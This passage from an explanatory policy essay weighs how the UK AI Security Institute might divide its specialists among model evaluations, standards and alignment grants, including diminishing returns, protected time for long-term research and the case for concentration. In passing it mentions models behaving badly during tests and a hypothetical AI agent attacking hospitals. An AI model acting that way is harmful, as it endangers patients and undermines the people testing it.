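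For an institute with more money than experts, a score per specialist is probably a better comparison than a score per pound. Suppose the evaluation needs five AISI specialists for a year, the standard needs two, and the grants need one to choose and supervise them. Per specialist, the evaluation scores about 13, the standard 10.8 and the grants 25. The grants come first, even though their chance of success hasn't changed, because most of the work happens in universities.

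Multiplying the numbers also treats a failed or late project as worthless, but a failed alignment project may still show other researchers what not to try, and a late standard may be useful for the next generation of models. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows a manager which estimate matters most. In this example, spending a few weeks asking independent mathematicians about the grants would be more useful than refining the estimates for the standard.

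### Mixed portfolios

Supporters of dividing a taskforce's effort among several kinds of work have a good argument even if the scores are exactly right, because a second project of the same kind usually adds less than the first. Suppose each further project of a kind is worth half as much as the one before. A taskforce that can run four projects should then choose two evaluations, worth 64.8 and 32.4, one round of grants, worth 25, and one standard, worth 21.6. A third evaluation would add only 16.2.

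Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason to spread the money. If each further evaluation were as useful as the last, and a government cared only about the average result, it should spend everything on evaluations, however unsure it was of the scores. But most governments also want to avoid getting nothing for their money. Tests and theory tend to fail for different reasons, so a dispute with Washington that stopped AISI from testing new models would not stop a mathematician from working on debate. A small programme can also show whether a larger one would be worthwhile. AISI could learn within a couple of years whether its grant holders were answering the questions it set them, long before anybody knew whether alignment was solvable.

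### A protected share for long-term work

Some people would go further and reserve a fixed share of the budget for research that has no immediate use. Long-term work is easy to postpone because no minister is waiting for it, and each postponement looks reasonable by itself. The British government already protects basic science in a similar way. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, has £38.6 billion over four years, of which £14 billion (36%) is for "curiosity-driven research", according to DSIT. AISI has a narrower purpose, so its protected share could reasonably be smaller.

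The main objection to reserving money for research is that urgent requests will still pull staff away from it. Suppose AISI sets aside 20% of its specialists for long-term questions. Ten times a year, a new model or an incident takes them away for two weeks, and they need another week to get back into their own work. They lose 30 of perhaps 46 working weeks, so only about 7% of specialist time goes to long-term questions, although the accounts still show 20%.

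AISI's recruitment gives some support to this worry. In its August advertisement, AISI promises staff "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure", but also warns that over the next twelve months the cyber and autonomous systems team will have to move faster, deliver more complex research and evaluations, and work more closely with companies and government than ever before. Staff have no product to ship, but they still face many pressures from ministers and model releases.

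A taskforce could respond by protecting named people's time for a fixed period and requiring its director to approve any interruption. It could also publish how many of their days it had used for other work and give them back later. The rule needs an exception for real emergencies, such as an AI agent attacking hospitals, when no director should refuse to lend an expert. Grants provide stronger protection, because a minister can't order a university mathematician to spend the week on an incident plan. This may justify ranking grants higher than Clark did, if the funding lasts. But ministers can cancel a grant programme, and AISI already expects a gap after its first round.

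### Concentration

Cavanaugh and Camilleri favour concentrating resources. They call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset, warn against overstretching them, and want the institute to work where it can add something unique. An expert team often needs a minimum number of people. A team of fifteen specialists in biological risk can include a virologist, someone who has run laboratory trials and engineers to build the tests, while a team of three may spend most of its time keeping up with other people's work. AISI lists seven examples of its research areas, so a hundred specialists would average about 14 in each, and some areas probably have far fewer.

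But a taskforce that concentrates on what it does best today may be unprepared when the problem changes. If AISI had put everyone on hacking tests in 2025, it would have had nobody ready to investigate why models behaved badly during those tests in 2026. Concentration is also hard to practise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend it, yet they propose three new directions for AISI, and one of them, helping to build a British industry that tests and certifies AI, would take AISI beyond its present remit.

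Small institutes have a much stronger case for concentrating their resources. If CAISSI spread its $10 million a year evenly over AISI's seven areas, each would get about $1.4 million, which would not pay for many experts, computers and laboratory studies. A small institute could do more by choosing one subject that larger ones neglect and relying on their results for the rest, provided they keep publishing.
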